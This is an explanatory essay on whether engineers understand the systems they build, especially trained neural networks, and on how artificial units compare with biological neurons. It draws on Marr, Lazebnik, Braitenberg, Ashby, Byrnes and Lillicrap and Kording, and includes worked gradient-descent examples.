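# Whether Building a System Makes It Easier to Understand, and How Far Artificial Neural Networks Resemble the Brain

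## What counts as understanding, and what a neuron is

An artificial neural network is a computer program in which many simple units, loosely based on nerve cells, pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight, and the weights largely determine what the network does. A large network has billions of weights. People write the program that adjusts them but do not choose their values.

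Engineers often cannot explain how a finished artificial neural network reaches its answers, even though they wrote the code. This complicates the common belief that people understand what they build and struggle to understand what evolved. People also compare these networks with the brain, because it inspired the idea of the unit. Whether building a system brings understanding and whether networks resemble brains are separate questions, and the answer to each depends a good deal on what "understanding" and "neuron" mean.

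### Designed, evolved and trained systems

In a designed system, people chose the parts and their arrangement for stated reasons. For example, an engineer could explain why a supermarket cash register contains a given circuit.

An evolved system got its shape from variation and selection, either in nature or in a computer. The frog's retina is an example. The neuroscientist David Marr recounts research on it in "The Philosophy and the Approach", the opening chapter of his book *Vision* (1982). In 1953 the physiologist Horace Barlow described cells in the retina that fire hardest when something like a small black disc moves to and fro in front of the eye. Intact frogs turn towards such a disc, jump and snap, which suggested that the cells were "bug detectors".

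Nobody chose those cells for a reason that one could look up. Jacob (1977), in *Evolution and Tinkering*, compared natural selection to a tinkerer who makes something workable out of string, bits of wood and old cardboard. An engineer works from a plan, with materials and tools that fit it, whereas a tinkerer has no plan and may use any scrap in several ways. Jacob meant the comparison loosely, because he thought natural selection had no real analogy in human behaviour. It still gives one reason to expect trouble in understanding an evolved system, since a part may have no single purpose.

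People choose a trained system's architecture (the layout of the units) and learning rule (the procedure that changes the weights), and training on data then sets the weights. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that names the objects in photographs, while the trained version has millions of weights, which hold everything it has learned about what objects look like.

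The categories overlap. Natural selection shaped the anatomy of an animal's brain and its ways of learning, but experience has been changing its synapses since birth, so an adult brain is a product of both evolution and learning.

### Tests of understanding

People who argue about whether anyone understands a system use at least four tests: predicting its behaviour, repairing it, building a replacement, and describing it briefly. A person can pass one of these tests and fail another.

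One test of understanding is whether someone can predict what the system will do in a case nobody has tried. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that developers cannot rule out harmful behaviour in their models because they do not know the mechanisms well enough to foresee it. But some predictions are easy to make. Anyone can find out what a trained network will output by running it, and Lillicrap and Kording allow that a simplified model of human eye movements might predict them well enough for practical use. The test is demanding only when the prediction has to come from a person's account of the mechanism.

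The best-known argument for using repair as a test of understanding is Yuri Lazebnik's short essay *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002). Lazebnik, a biologist who studied how cells kill themselves (apoptosis), had noticed that the number of papers in biology was growing faster than insight. More than 23,000 publications had dealt with a single protein, p53, yet its role seemed only more mysterious. To see whether biologists' methods were at fault, he imagined applying them to something people already understood, a broken transistor radio with about a hundred components.

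His imaginary biologists know only that the box should play music. They buy many working radios, open them, and sort the parts by colour and shape. Then they remove parts one at a time, or fire metal particles at the radios and look for the damage behind each malfunction. One of them finds a wire whose removal stops the music, traces it to a long extendable object, and names that object the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory shows that some radios need a graphite object instead, and a feud follows. The biologists eventually catalogue every part, every connection and the effect of every removal. This lets them mend some radios by replacing parts that are visibly damaged, such as one that is red in working radios but is now black and smells burnt. But this radio also has tunable parts, and a badly tuned part looks just like a well tuned one. Lazebnik doubted that the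 biologists would ever mend that fault, except by luck.

An engineer or a trained repairman could fix the radio. Lazebnik attributed the difference to language. A circuit diagram uses standard symbols and gives the quantities that matter, such as a capacitor's capacitance, and a reader can pick out an amplifier in a device they have never seen. Biologists can rarely calculate anything from their diagrams of proteins joined by arrows. This is a thought experiment, and Lazebnik conceded that he might have exaggerated a little. The repairman can fix the radio without having built it because he has a diagram and the training to read it. Lazebnik's own radio was still broken when he wrote, partly because he no longer had the diagram.

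A harder test of understanding is whether we could build a replacement. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the methods of neuroscience on an early computer chip. They suggest that we understand a brain region when we can describe its inputs, outputs and workings so exactly that a synthetic part could replace it. Marr held his own work to much the same standard. In 1969 he had published a theory of the cerebellum, in which each of its 15 million Purkinje cells (a type of large neuron) could learn over 200 patterns. He later found the theory disappointing even if it was correct, because no one could learn from it how to program a mechanical arm.

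Building something is good evidence of understanding it only when the builder chose the parts knowing what each would do. People can train a neural network to classify images, for example, but they could not write the same network by hand.

Some writers also require an explanation to be short enough to hold in mind. Lillicrap and Kording treat a compact description as necessary, at least so far, for anything they would call understanding. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules in order of priority cannot lose. Nobody has found a comparably short recipe for Go. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a similar requirement for statistical models "simulatability". A person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time. Lipton distinguishes this from "decomposability",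 which requires each input, parameter and calculation to make intuitive sense by itself.

By these standards, a long list of rules or a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a small neural network. Size alone can make a system hard to understand, whatever its origin. A part that is easy to read can also be misleading. Lipton notes that in a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age or a weak immune system.

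### Marr's three levels

These tests don't specify what an explanation should be about. Marr argued that any machine that processes information needs explaining at three levels, which he illustrated with a cash register.

At the computational level, one asks what a machine does and why. A cash register adds, and Marr derived this from what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and the order in which goods reach the cashier should not affect the total. Splitting the goods into two piles and paying for each separately should not change the total either, and buying an item and then returning it should cost zero. Marr argued, without referring to digits or circuits, that only addition meets all these conditions, so a register that multiplied the prices would be doing the wrong thing.

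The level of representation and algorithm concerns how the machine does its task. Thirty-seven can be written as 37, XXXVII or, in binary, 100101, and the procedure for adding depends on which notation is used. To add 37 and 25 in decimal, one adds 7 and 5, writes 2, carries 1, and then adds 3, 2 and 1 to get 62. Roman numerals would need a different procedure. The notation also affects which properties are easy to see, such as whether a number is a power of two in binary or a power of ten in decimal.

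The implementation level concerns what physically carries out the procedure. A cash register uses wires and transistors, while a child adding from right to left with a pencil may follow the same algorithm using a brain. Marr gave the example of a computer that two engineers built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set, to run the standard unbeatable method for tic-tac-toe.

Marr thought the levels were only loosely connected, so a person could understand one thoroughly and still not understand another. He also thought that some facts belong mainly to one level. The afterimage one sees after staring at a light bulb is mostly a matter of physical mechanism. Explaining the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations, also requires an account of the two three-dimensional shapes that fit the drawing. There need not be exactly three levels. *From Understanding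 Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, an earlier paper by Marr and Poggio, set out four, with a separate one for committing an algorithm to particular mechanisms.

The levels help to explain the split result in Lazebnik's story. A catalogue of parts is enough for replacing a burnt one, which requires knowledge only of the hardware, but retuning the radio requires some idea of what the circuit is supposed to do.

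### The artificial unit

A single artificial unit is simple enough to pass every one of these tests. It computes

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

or, more compactly, y = f(Σ wᵢxᵢ + b). The x's are the inputs, the w's are their weights, b is a bias that shifts the total up or down, and f is a fixed function. A common choice for f is the rectifier, which leaves a positive total alone and turns a negative one into zero.

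A unit with inputs 1 and 0.5, weights 0.8 and −0.4, and a bias of 0.1 computes the total 0.8 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.7. The rectifier doesn't change positive totals, so the output is also 0.7.

Now suppose the right answer, the target t, was 1. Training needs a measure of how wrong the unit is, the loss, and here the loss is (y − t)²/2, or 0.045. Gradient descent changes each weight and the bias a little in whichever direction lowers the loss, by an amount proportional to the slope of the loss with respect to that number. The slope with respect to the output is y − t = −0.3. The slope for each weight is −0.3 times the input on that connection, and for the bias it is simply −0.3. With a step size of 0.1, one subtracts a tenth of each slope:

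| | Before | Slope | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weight | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.83 |
| Second weight | −0.4 | −0.15 | −0.385 |
| Bias | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.13 |

The output is now 0.83 − 0.1925 + 0.13 = 0.7675, which is closer to 1. The first weight moved twice as far as the second because its input was twice as large. Each further step on the same example again multiplies the remaining error by 0.775, so ten steps in all would bring the output to about 0.98. If the total had been negative, the output and the slope would both have been zero, and the step would have changed nothing.

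### From one unit to a trained network

Units form layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. Those between the input and output layers are called hidden units. The training examples give targets for the output units but not for the hidden ones, so during learning it is not obvious how much a hidden unit contributed to an error.

Backpropagation solves this with the chain rule. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) describes a procedure with two passes. The forward pass computes the output of every unit, layer by layer. The backward pass starts from the error at the output. The slope of the loss with respect to a hidden unit's output is a sum over the units it feeds, where each term is the slope with respect to that unit's total input multiplied by the connecting weight. Repeating this calculation back through the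 layers gives a slope for every weight, and each weight then changes by a step like the one above.

Their smallest example is a network that a reader can check by hand. It has six inputs that are each on or off, two hidden units and one output unit, with 17 adjustable numbers in all. The network learns to tell whether the pattern of inputs is symmetrical about its middle. The weights started as random numbers between −0.3 and 0.3, and training took 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible patterns. The weights into one hidden unit ended up as 14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6 and −14.2. The other hidden unit had nearly the same values with the signs reversed.

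If only the first and last inputs are on, their weights of 14.2 and −14.2 cancel, both hidden units stay off, and the output unit comes on, indicating symmetry. If only the first input is on, nothing cancels the 14.2, so one hidden unit comes on and suppresses the output. The sizes of the weights are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, so an asymmetrical pattern cannot cancel by accident. These weights were learned rather than chosen by a person, but a paragraph is enough to explain them, so training does not by itself make a system opaque.

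In a larger example, a network stored two matching family trees, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in total. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", the network had to name the relative. Rumelhart and colleagues trained it on 100 of the 104 facts, and it got the other four right. One hidden unit had learned to separate English from Italian people, another tracked generation and a third tracked the branch of the family. The input didn't explicitly encode any of these features, since it used a separate unit for each person. The researchers could identify them from the weights, partly because they had shrunk every weight slightly after each change, so that only useful ones stayed large.

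A trained network consists of a layout, a choice of f, and a list of weights and biases. Anyone with these can compute the output for any input by multiplying, adding and applying f. The list does not include the training data or a reason for any entry. Lillicrap and Kording wrote in 2019 that neither they nor anyone they knew felt able to grasp how the processing really worked in image classifiers with millions of weights. In Marr's terms, people know the hardware completely and know the task they set, but they lack the algorithm, or at least a description of it much shorter than the list of weights.

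### The biological neuron

A biological neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends out its own. Branching fibres called dendrites collect most of the incoming signals, and a long fibre called the axon carries the output. The junction between one neuron's axon and the next cell is called a synapse. If enough excitation arrives at nearly the same time to pass a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels along the axon. Spikes are all-or-none, so stronger excitation does not produce a larger spike. Excitatory synapses make the cell more likely to fire, and inhibitory synapses make it less likely.

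*A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943) reports that impulses travel at less than one metre per second in thin axons and more than 150 in thick ones, and that crossing a synapse takes over half a millisecond. McCulloch and Pitts knew of no case in which a single synapse had fired a neuron by itself. Marr estimated that a brain has roughly ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells.

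The artificial unit roughly copies this. A weight stands for the strength of a synapse, positive if the synapse excites and negative if it inhibits, like the −0.4 in the worked example. The bias corresponds to the threshold with its sign reversed. One of many differences is that the unit outputs a graded number, while a neuron emits spikes.

McCulloch and Pitts also showed what excitation and inhibition can do together. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment leaves a feeling of heat, while one that stays there feels only cold. They designed a small network, on paper, that would produce this illusion. Its "heat" neuron fires if the heat receptor was active one synaptic delay ago, or if the cold receptor was active three delays ago and silent two delays ago. Its "cold" neuron fires if the cold receptor was active both one and two delays ago. They added that other networks, under other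 assumptions about the receptors, would give the same illusion. Reproducing the illusion therefore does not establish how the brain is wired, and the same problem affects any attempt to infer a brain's mechanism from an animal's behaviour.

### From logic to backpropagation

Because a neuron either fires or does not, McCulloch and Pitts could treat each firing as a true or false statement and a whole network as a piece of logic. The structure of their networks never changed. They knew that real nervous systems learn, but they substituted an equivalent fictitious network with fixed connections, which they did not regard as a factual explanation of learning. Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, complained that such logical models needed far more exact wiring than biology seemed to provide. His perceptron, "a hypothetical nervous system, or machine", kept the threshold units with their excitatory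 and inhibitory inputs, but he wired many of them at random and let activity and reinforcement change how strongly they influenced the response. He analysed it with probability theory, since only the rough organisation of such a system was known. The perceptron's intermediate units still had fixed input connections, so they could not learn representations of their own. Backpropagation removed that limit in the 1980s, when Rumelhart and colleagues, David Parker and Yann Le Cun independently found versions of it. At each stage people specified less of the finished network. McCulloch and Pitts could construct a network to order, connection by connection, whereas Rumelhart and colleagues let training determine what the hidden units represented. Their work was also less closely tied to biology. They wrote that their procedure, as it stood, was not a plausible model of how brains learn, though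 they thought its results made it worth looking for a version that was.

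## The view that people understand what they design

The idea that people know what they make is much older than computers. Giambattista Vico, an eighteenth-century Italian philosopher, thought that the Latin *verum*, "true", had the same meaning as *factum*, "made", and inferred that the sages of ancient Italy believed that "the true is precisely what is made". According to LibreTexts' *The Roots of Forward Engineering*, this led Vico to argue that humans could understand only what they had made, which is why he studied human creations such as the law. He wrote that to know something "is to put together the elements of things".

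That last remark suggests a better argument than the meanings of Latin words, which are weak evidence about knowledge. Someone who assembles a machine has to decide where every part goes and usually has a reason for each decision, while someone who finds the machine has to infer those reasons, if there were any.

"People understand what they build" can mean at least three things: that designers know their own designs, that building something to do a job is easier than working out how an existing thing does it, or that people who build a learning system therefore know what it learns. The arguments for these claims differ, and a person can accept one claim and reject another.

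### What designers know

The engineers who built Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, understood their design thoroughly. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss the program in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book on the dangers of superhuman AI. They write that the engineers could have explained exactly what every number in the program meant, including those it generated while running, and could have predicted with some confidence how changing a number would change the program's behaviour. The engineers would not have included a part without knowing what it did.

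Knowing every part of a machine does not make its behaviour easy to predict. Deep Blue's engineers could not have predicted its move in a new chess position without repeating its search. A simpler case is the "tortoise", a small wheeled robot that William Grey Walter, a pioneer of robotics, first built in 1948. It had two radio tubes, two motors, a light sensor and a touch sensor. In dim light it drove forward while its front wheel slowly turned, so it wandered. In moderate light the steering stopped and it headed for the light. In bright light the steering ran at double speed and it veered away. When its shell was knocked, it began a routine for getting round obstacles and briefly stopped responding to light.

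Grey Walter photographed the paths of these robots and called their behaviour "remarkably unpredictable". One robot jigged about in front of a mirror, because the mirror reflected its lamp and was also an obstacle. He could explain this movement from the rules he had built in, but much of its complexity came from the mirror rather than the circuit. A designer may therefore be able to explain a behaviour without being able to predict it.

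Designers also use parts without being able to explain why they work. In *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*, Yudkowsky and Soares mention SwiGLU, a component of many large language models (programs, such as chatbots, that learn to predict text). Researchers found it by trying alternatives. The paper that introduced it does not explain why it works and attributes its success to "divine benevolence". Choosing a part for its test results in this way is closer to how natural selection works than to how IBM's engineers worked.

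A commenter on the online essay *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* drew a similar distinction among things people engineer. There is a straightforward answer to why a bridge, a plane or the Linux kernel (the core of a widely used operating system) behaves oddly, but often none for a plant cultivar, most drugs or a trained model. A plant breeder can choose the parents of a new variety and keep the best offspring without knowing why they are the best. So the claim that designers understand their designs is close to true where people chose each part for what it does, but much weaker where they chose the whole thing because it worked.

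### Uphill analysis and downhill invention

In *Vehicles: Experiments in Synthetic Psychology* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg proposed a "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention". The law holds, in the words of the web page *Braitenberg Vehicles*, that it is much harder "to guess internal structure just from the observation of behavior" than to create a structure that produces the behaviour. Braitenberg illustrated the law with imaginary vehicles of increasing complexity.

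One of the simplest vehicles has a light sensor on each side of its front and a motor for each of its two wheels. The designer chooses only whether each sensor connects to the motor on the same side or the opposite side, and whether light speeds that motor up or slows it down.

Suppose a lamp is ahead and to the left, so the left sensor reads 3 and the right sensor reads 2. If light speeds up the motors, let each wheel's speed equal the reading it receives. If light slows them down, let the speed be 5 minus the reading. The vehicle turns away from its faster wheel.

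| Wires | Effect of light | Left wheel | Right wheel | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Speeds up | 3 | 2 | Turns away from the lamp |
| Crossed | Speeds up | 2 | 3 | Turns towards the lamp, ever faster |
| Straight | Slows down | 2 | 3 | Turns towards the lamp and slows |
| Crossed | Slows down | 3 | 2 | Slows near the lamp, then turns away |

Lecture notes from Sarah Lawrence College describe the character an onlooker might see in each of these four vehicles. Of the two that light speeds up, the one with straight wires is a "coward" and the one with crossed wires is "aggressive". Of the two that light slows down, the one with straight wires "loves" the lamp and stays close to it, while the one with crossed wires likes the lamp but keeps looking for other lamps.

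An observer who sees only that the vehicle's path bends towards the lamp can narrow the four circuits to two. Watching the speed as well would separate those two, but only if the observer already knew that the machine contained nothing except two sensors, two wires and two motors. Even then, different designs could produce the same behaviour. A sensor that measures darkness, with an output of 5 minus the light, could drive a motor through a wire that speeds it up. The motor would receive exactly the same numbers as in a vehicle whose light sensor slows the motor down, so an outside observer could not tell the two apart, but the designer would know which sensor they had chosen.

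Cosma Shalizi, a statistician who reviewed the book, drew an encouraging conclusion from the law. If designing a mechanism is easier than working out how nature built one, then nature's mechanism may not be too complicated to understand, and may only look that way to people who have to work backwards.

The law does not guarantee that an invented mechanism will match the natural one. A vehicle that circles a lamp like a moth shows that a moth could work with two wires, not that it does. McCulloch and Pitts faced the same limit with the network they designed on paper for the illusion of heat. The law also doesn't cover things that are hard to invent. Braitenberg's first five vehicles are easy to build as real robots, but his sixth comes from evolution, and later ones learn. From the sixth on, the person who sets up the process no longer chooses the wires.

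### Byrnes's argument about the brain

In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (2020), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes applied similar reasoning to the most complicated case. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Byrnes argued that people could copy what is useful about the brain without ever learning how its cells do it.

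He began with reasons for pessimism about understanding the cells. An electronic circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved in the 1990s relied on physical quirks of its chip that no engineer would have used. A neuron's main job is to turn inputs into outputs, but it probably also has dozens of incidental properties, and evolution may have put any of them to use. A dendrite, for instance, also acts as a spring if something tugs on it. To explain some small function of the brain, researchers might have to measure mechanical stress on cell membranes, or the flow of chemicals that seem to have nothing to do with firing. Even then, the best available account might be a simulation.

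Byrnes was more optimistic about understanding what the cells achieve. Animals survive by exploiting regularities in their surroundings. He reasoned that if a brain circuit does something useful, there has to be an intelligible account of what it does and why that helps, and a programmer with that account can write new code for the same job. His example was the crustacean stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of a few dozen neurons that researchers still cannot fully explain. It produces a rhythm, which Byrnes said he could do "in one line of Python". In Marr's terms, he expected a messy implementation but a simple computational level.

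He concluded from this that the key operating principles of human intelligence would be far easier to understand than those of a microscopic worm with 100 neurons. A commenter objected that "key operating principles" must mean different things for humans and for the worm. Byrnes more or less conceded this when he clarified the phrase. For humans he meant the principles behind a known set of abilities, such as holding a conversation or inventing technology, while for the worm he meant those behind everything its nervous system does to help it survive and reproduce, including responses to situations that arise once in five generations. The worm would presumably be easier to understand than the human if the question were only how it produces some particular behaviour.

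Byrnes was most confident about the neocortex, the large outer part of the human brain. He regards it as a fairly uniform machine that learns patterns, builds a predictive model and uses it to choose rewarding actions. Still, he called his belief that people already vaguely understand its algorithms a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling". He was much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, which he thinks produce inborn reactions. An instinct might help in 500 situations that our ancestors met and do harm in another 499. Evolution would keep it because it helps on balance, but there would be no simple explanation of what it is for.

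The step from "useful" to "easy to program" is the most open to doubt. Recognising a dog in a photograph is useful and depends on regularities in how dogs look, yet nobody has managed to write those regularities down as a short program. Based on his view of the neocortex, Byrnes could reply that a programmer has to copy only the procedure that learns about dogs, which may be simple even if the resulting knowledge is not. But his argument would then be about learning procedures, and a person could accept it and still not know what a particular brain or network has learned.

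Researchers have since solved two of the puzzles that Byrnes used to support his pessimism about mechanisms. One involved the Busy Beaver function, which is defined using very simple computers called Turing machines. It gives the largest number of marks that any machine with *n* internal states leaves on an initially blank tape, counting only machines that eventually stop. To find this number, researchers must work out which machines never stop. In 2020 nobody knew the value for five states, so even tiny programs could behave in ways that no one could explain. Researchers determined the five-state value in 2024.

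The other puzzle was the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns a striking pattern in the zeros of a function that is simple to define. Mathematicians had checked the pattern in a great many cases but could not explain why it held. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model Claude.

Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on the Busy Beaver function or the Riemann hypothesis. He called his speculation that some programs can never be understood "not an important part of my argument", and he noted that the Busy Beaver function becomes formally undecidable for larger machines, by 1,919 states at the latest. He assumed that an explanation for the Riemann hypothesis probably existed, and was only struck that no one had found it. He used both examples to make it plausible that simple parts can produce regular behaviour for reasons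 that are very hard to find. The evolved circuit and the crustacean neurons are physical examples of the same thing. The claim that useful functions are simple rests on different grounds.

The proof arguably supports his view. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical arguments, instead of an ordinary paper in English. That is probably more Lean code than humans have ever written. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Someone may find a shorter proof, but in the days after the announcement, mathematicians knew that the pattern held and had no explanation that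 a person could understand.

### Restricting how a thing is made

Mathematicians accepted this proof within a day, too soon for anyone to have read it. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities explain their confidence. Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Several proof-checking programs, some written by outside contributors and in different programming languages, then went through the steps. Lean accepts only certain kinds of step, so a machine can check each one without understanding the whole proof.

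A more general argument from computer security is that people who want to prove a complex artefact safe should restrict how they make it. If they use any method that works and only inspect the result afterwards, proving it safe may be hopeless, even if the artefact is tiny.

A short program takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. The program repeats this until it reaches 1. Starting from 6, it goes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2 before it stops. The Collatz problem is whether the program stops for every starting number, and mathematicians worked on it for decades without solving it. An inspector who found these few lines inside a larger program would have great difficulty proving that the larger program could never get stuck.

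A programmer can ensure that a program will stop by using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they begin. A loop set to run 1,000 times stops after 1,000 rounds, whatever happens inside it. If a language allows no other kind of loop or repetition, every program in it eventually stops, and nobody has to check each one. However, some programs cannot be written in such a language. Verified software, which comes with a machine-checked proof that it meets a specification, relies on restrictions of this kind.

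This is a strong argument that designers can have assurance about what they make, but assurance is narrower than understanding. A limit on loops guarantees that a program stops, but does not guarantee that its answer is right. Similarly, the checks on Alpöge's proof establish that the Riemann hypothesis is true without showing why. A restricted method is also useful only if it can do the job. Ordinary training puts few restrictions on what the weights compute, so someone who wants to prove that a trained network is safe is in much the same position as the inspector with the unknown program.

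### Grown, not built

Developers train networks because they do not know how to write the equivalent programs themselves. Chris Olah, who pioneered the attempt to reverse engineer trained networks, made this point in a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. He said networks had learned to do things that "no human knows how to write a computer program to do directly", such as translating text very accurately. He compared this to the arrival of an alien organism with the same abilities, which he said biologists would fight one another for the right to study.

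The same gap exists in language models. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), researchers do not know how to choose good values for a model's billions or trillions of parameters in advance. They start with random values, which training adjusts as the model makes trillions of predictions of the next word in snippets of text.

For this reason, people who think that design brings understanding often deny that anyone designed these models in the full sense. Amodei credits Olah with saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built". In ordinary software, a video game character speaks a line because a person programmed it in. Amodei compares training a model to growing a plant or a bacterial colony. A gardener picks the species, supplies water and light, and sets up a trellis, but does not decide where each leaf goes. AI developers likewise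 set the conditions for training, and the model's internal mechanisms emerge from them. He adds that people understand many systems, including snowflakes and economies, in principle but not in detail.

Yudkowsky and Soares called the second chapter of their book "Grown, Not Crafted". In *Why does gradient descent matter?* they explain why experts sometimes sound as if they disagree about whether this description is right. AI researchers write normal, readable code, but that code is "the automated machinery for tweaking trillions of numbers trillions of times", and the AI is what the machinery produces. An engineer who hears that nobody understands what goes on inside an AI may think this means that nobody understands training, and be annoyed, because engineers know a great deal about training. They learn from experiments which changes tend to produce more capable models, and they can do this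 for months without looking at a single weight.

Both sides of that exchange can be right, because people can write a model's training code without knowing what the model learned. In *Intelligence Isn’t Ineffable*, Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the idea that intelligence can't be understood. They think it has general principles that people could discover, much as people came to understand fire without being able to say which splinter of a log would ignite first. But they doubt that a complete and short description of a model like ChatGPT has to exist, since the same behaviour might have a thousand separate causes in different parts of the network.

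### Ashby's Homeostat

Even before modern AI, people could build a machine that learned without knowing what it had learned. The Homeostat, built in 1948 by the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, showed this on a small scale. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sent the other three a current that depended on how far its magnet had swung, and these currents pushed the other magnets. Electrical settings fixed the strength and direction of each push. With some settings, all four magnets returned to the centre after a nudge, while with others the pushes built on one another and the magnets swung further and further out.

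When a magnet swung too far, by about 45 degrees, a switch in its unit stepped to the next of 25 positions. Each position had different settings, which Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The switch kept stepping until the magnets settled. Four switches with 25 positions each give 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations, the figure TIME reported in *The Thinking Machine*.

Ashby tested the machine by interfering with it. With a single unit connected to itself, he reversed a connection so that the magnet ran away. The next three positions failed to stabilize it, and the fourth succeeded. In a test with three units, he reversed the effect of the second on the third. By the time the magnets settled, the effect of the first on the second had also reversed, which compensated for his change. He also tied two magnets together with a glass fibre, which he had not thought of doing when he built the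 Homeostat. The machine found a combination that was stable only with the fibre in place, and the magnets became unstable again when he removed it.

Ashby knew the rule by which his machine, the Homeostat, changed, and he could predict that it would keep changing until it was stable. He could not deduce from the rule alone which combination it would stop at, because that also depended on the random table and on what he had done to the magnets. Grey Walter remarked that although the Homeostat was man-made, an experimenter could not tell exactly what its circuit was at any moment without "killing" it and dissecting out its "nervous system".

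This is a clear counterexample to the claim that people who build a learner know what it learns. They know what counts as success and how the machine changes when it fails, but this doesn't tell them how it will succeed. The small symmetry network of Rumelhart and colleagues is similar. Backpropagation does not specify weights in the ratio 1:2:4, and the researchers found that solution by examining the network after training.

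The Homeostat was a crude learner, however. It tried settings in a fixed random order, with no information about which change would help, whereas gradient descent calculates which way to adjust every weight. Anyone willing to switch the Homeostat off could also read the positions of its four switches, look up the settings and draw the complete circuit. The developers of a trained network can read every weight while it runs, but they still can't explain how it works. The Homeostat therefore shows that a builder may not know what state a machine has reached, but not that the state would be hard to understand once someone had read it.

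Ashby seems to have been untroubled. He told *TIME* that the method by which such a machine could learn to play chess "is now clear", though he did not know how long it would take. IBM's engineers eventually beat Kasparov by a different method, with a program whose numbers they had chosen themselves. Grey Walter reacted against the Homeostat's changing circuitry by building his tortoises, which had so few parts that he always knew the circuit.

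## The view that the difficulty lies in what is learned

Ashby could understand his Homeostat after switching it off, because it had only four switch positions to look up. A large trained network has billions of weights, and some researchers think it hardly matters who or what set them. In their view, any system that knows a great deal about the world will be hard to understand, because the world is complicated. An adult brain, a trained network and an equally knowledgeable program written by hand would all be hard to understand for the same reason.

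Byrnes put this as a dilemma in a comment on Cole Wyeth's essay *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025). If the hand-written code for an intelligent machine states that tyres are usually black, it must also state countless similar facts, and it will be "horrifically complicated and inscrutable". If it doesn't, the code must be a learning algorithm that will find out about tyres for itself. Such an algorithm might be short and clear, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, a 2020 language model that people often call inscrutable.

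The first half of the dilemma is weaker, because a very long list of plain statements would at least be readable one line at a time. But once the list has to cover exceptions, such as muddy tyres not being black, its entries start to depend on one another.

### Compressibility

Lillicrap and Kording developed this view at length in 2019. Their central idea is compressibility, or how far one can shorten a description without losing what makes it work. Three rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe. In Go, they argue, good play depends on a great many rules, and a player who knows any small number of them would still improve a lot by learning the rest. People have long tried to condense the game into instructional books, mostly without success.

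They think the number of possible games is part of the reason. If a game of Go lasts 800 moves, with 100 reasonable choices at each, there are 100⁸⁰⁰ = 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonable games. Knowledge that rules out half of them still leaves 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹, so it hardly helps.

But a game can have a huge number of possible games and still have a short recipe for winning. In Nim, players take turns removing counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With a million counters in each heap, nobody could list all the ways to play. Yet a player in a winning position needs only one rule, which is to write the heap sizes in binary and always leave an even number of ones in every column. People have long failed to find such a rule for Go, and that failure is better evidence that Go has no short recipe than the size of the game is.

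Lillicrap and Kording are more persuasive about everyday knowledge. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song mentions red ones. People aren't born knowing these facts and couldn't derive them from a general principle. Lillicrap and Kording cite estimates that people know roughly 30,000 categories of object and more than a megabyte of information about their own language. They conclude that most of the information in a working mind comes from the world and probably cannot be compressed much.

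Proponents of this view found some support in attempts to shrink artificial networks, for example by training a small network to imitate a large one. As of 2019, researchers could not easily shrink networks that classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. They had also failed to translate even the much simpler networks that recognise handwritten digits into a form that people could read.

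Many neuroscientists hope to describe the brain with a few quantities, as physicists describe the enormous number of atoms in a gas with quantities such as temperature and pressure. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that the comparison holds, because the atoms in a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and may carry traces of the animal's whole life. They expect short models to work only where the task is simple, as with the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head turns.

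This view is a conjecture, and its proponents acknowledge several ways it could be wrong. Someone might invent an intermediate language in which people could write an image classifier directly. Brains might be more modular or noisier than artificial networks, and so easier to describe. Or perhaps people will never understand such systems but a superhuman AI could.

### Studying how a system learns

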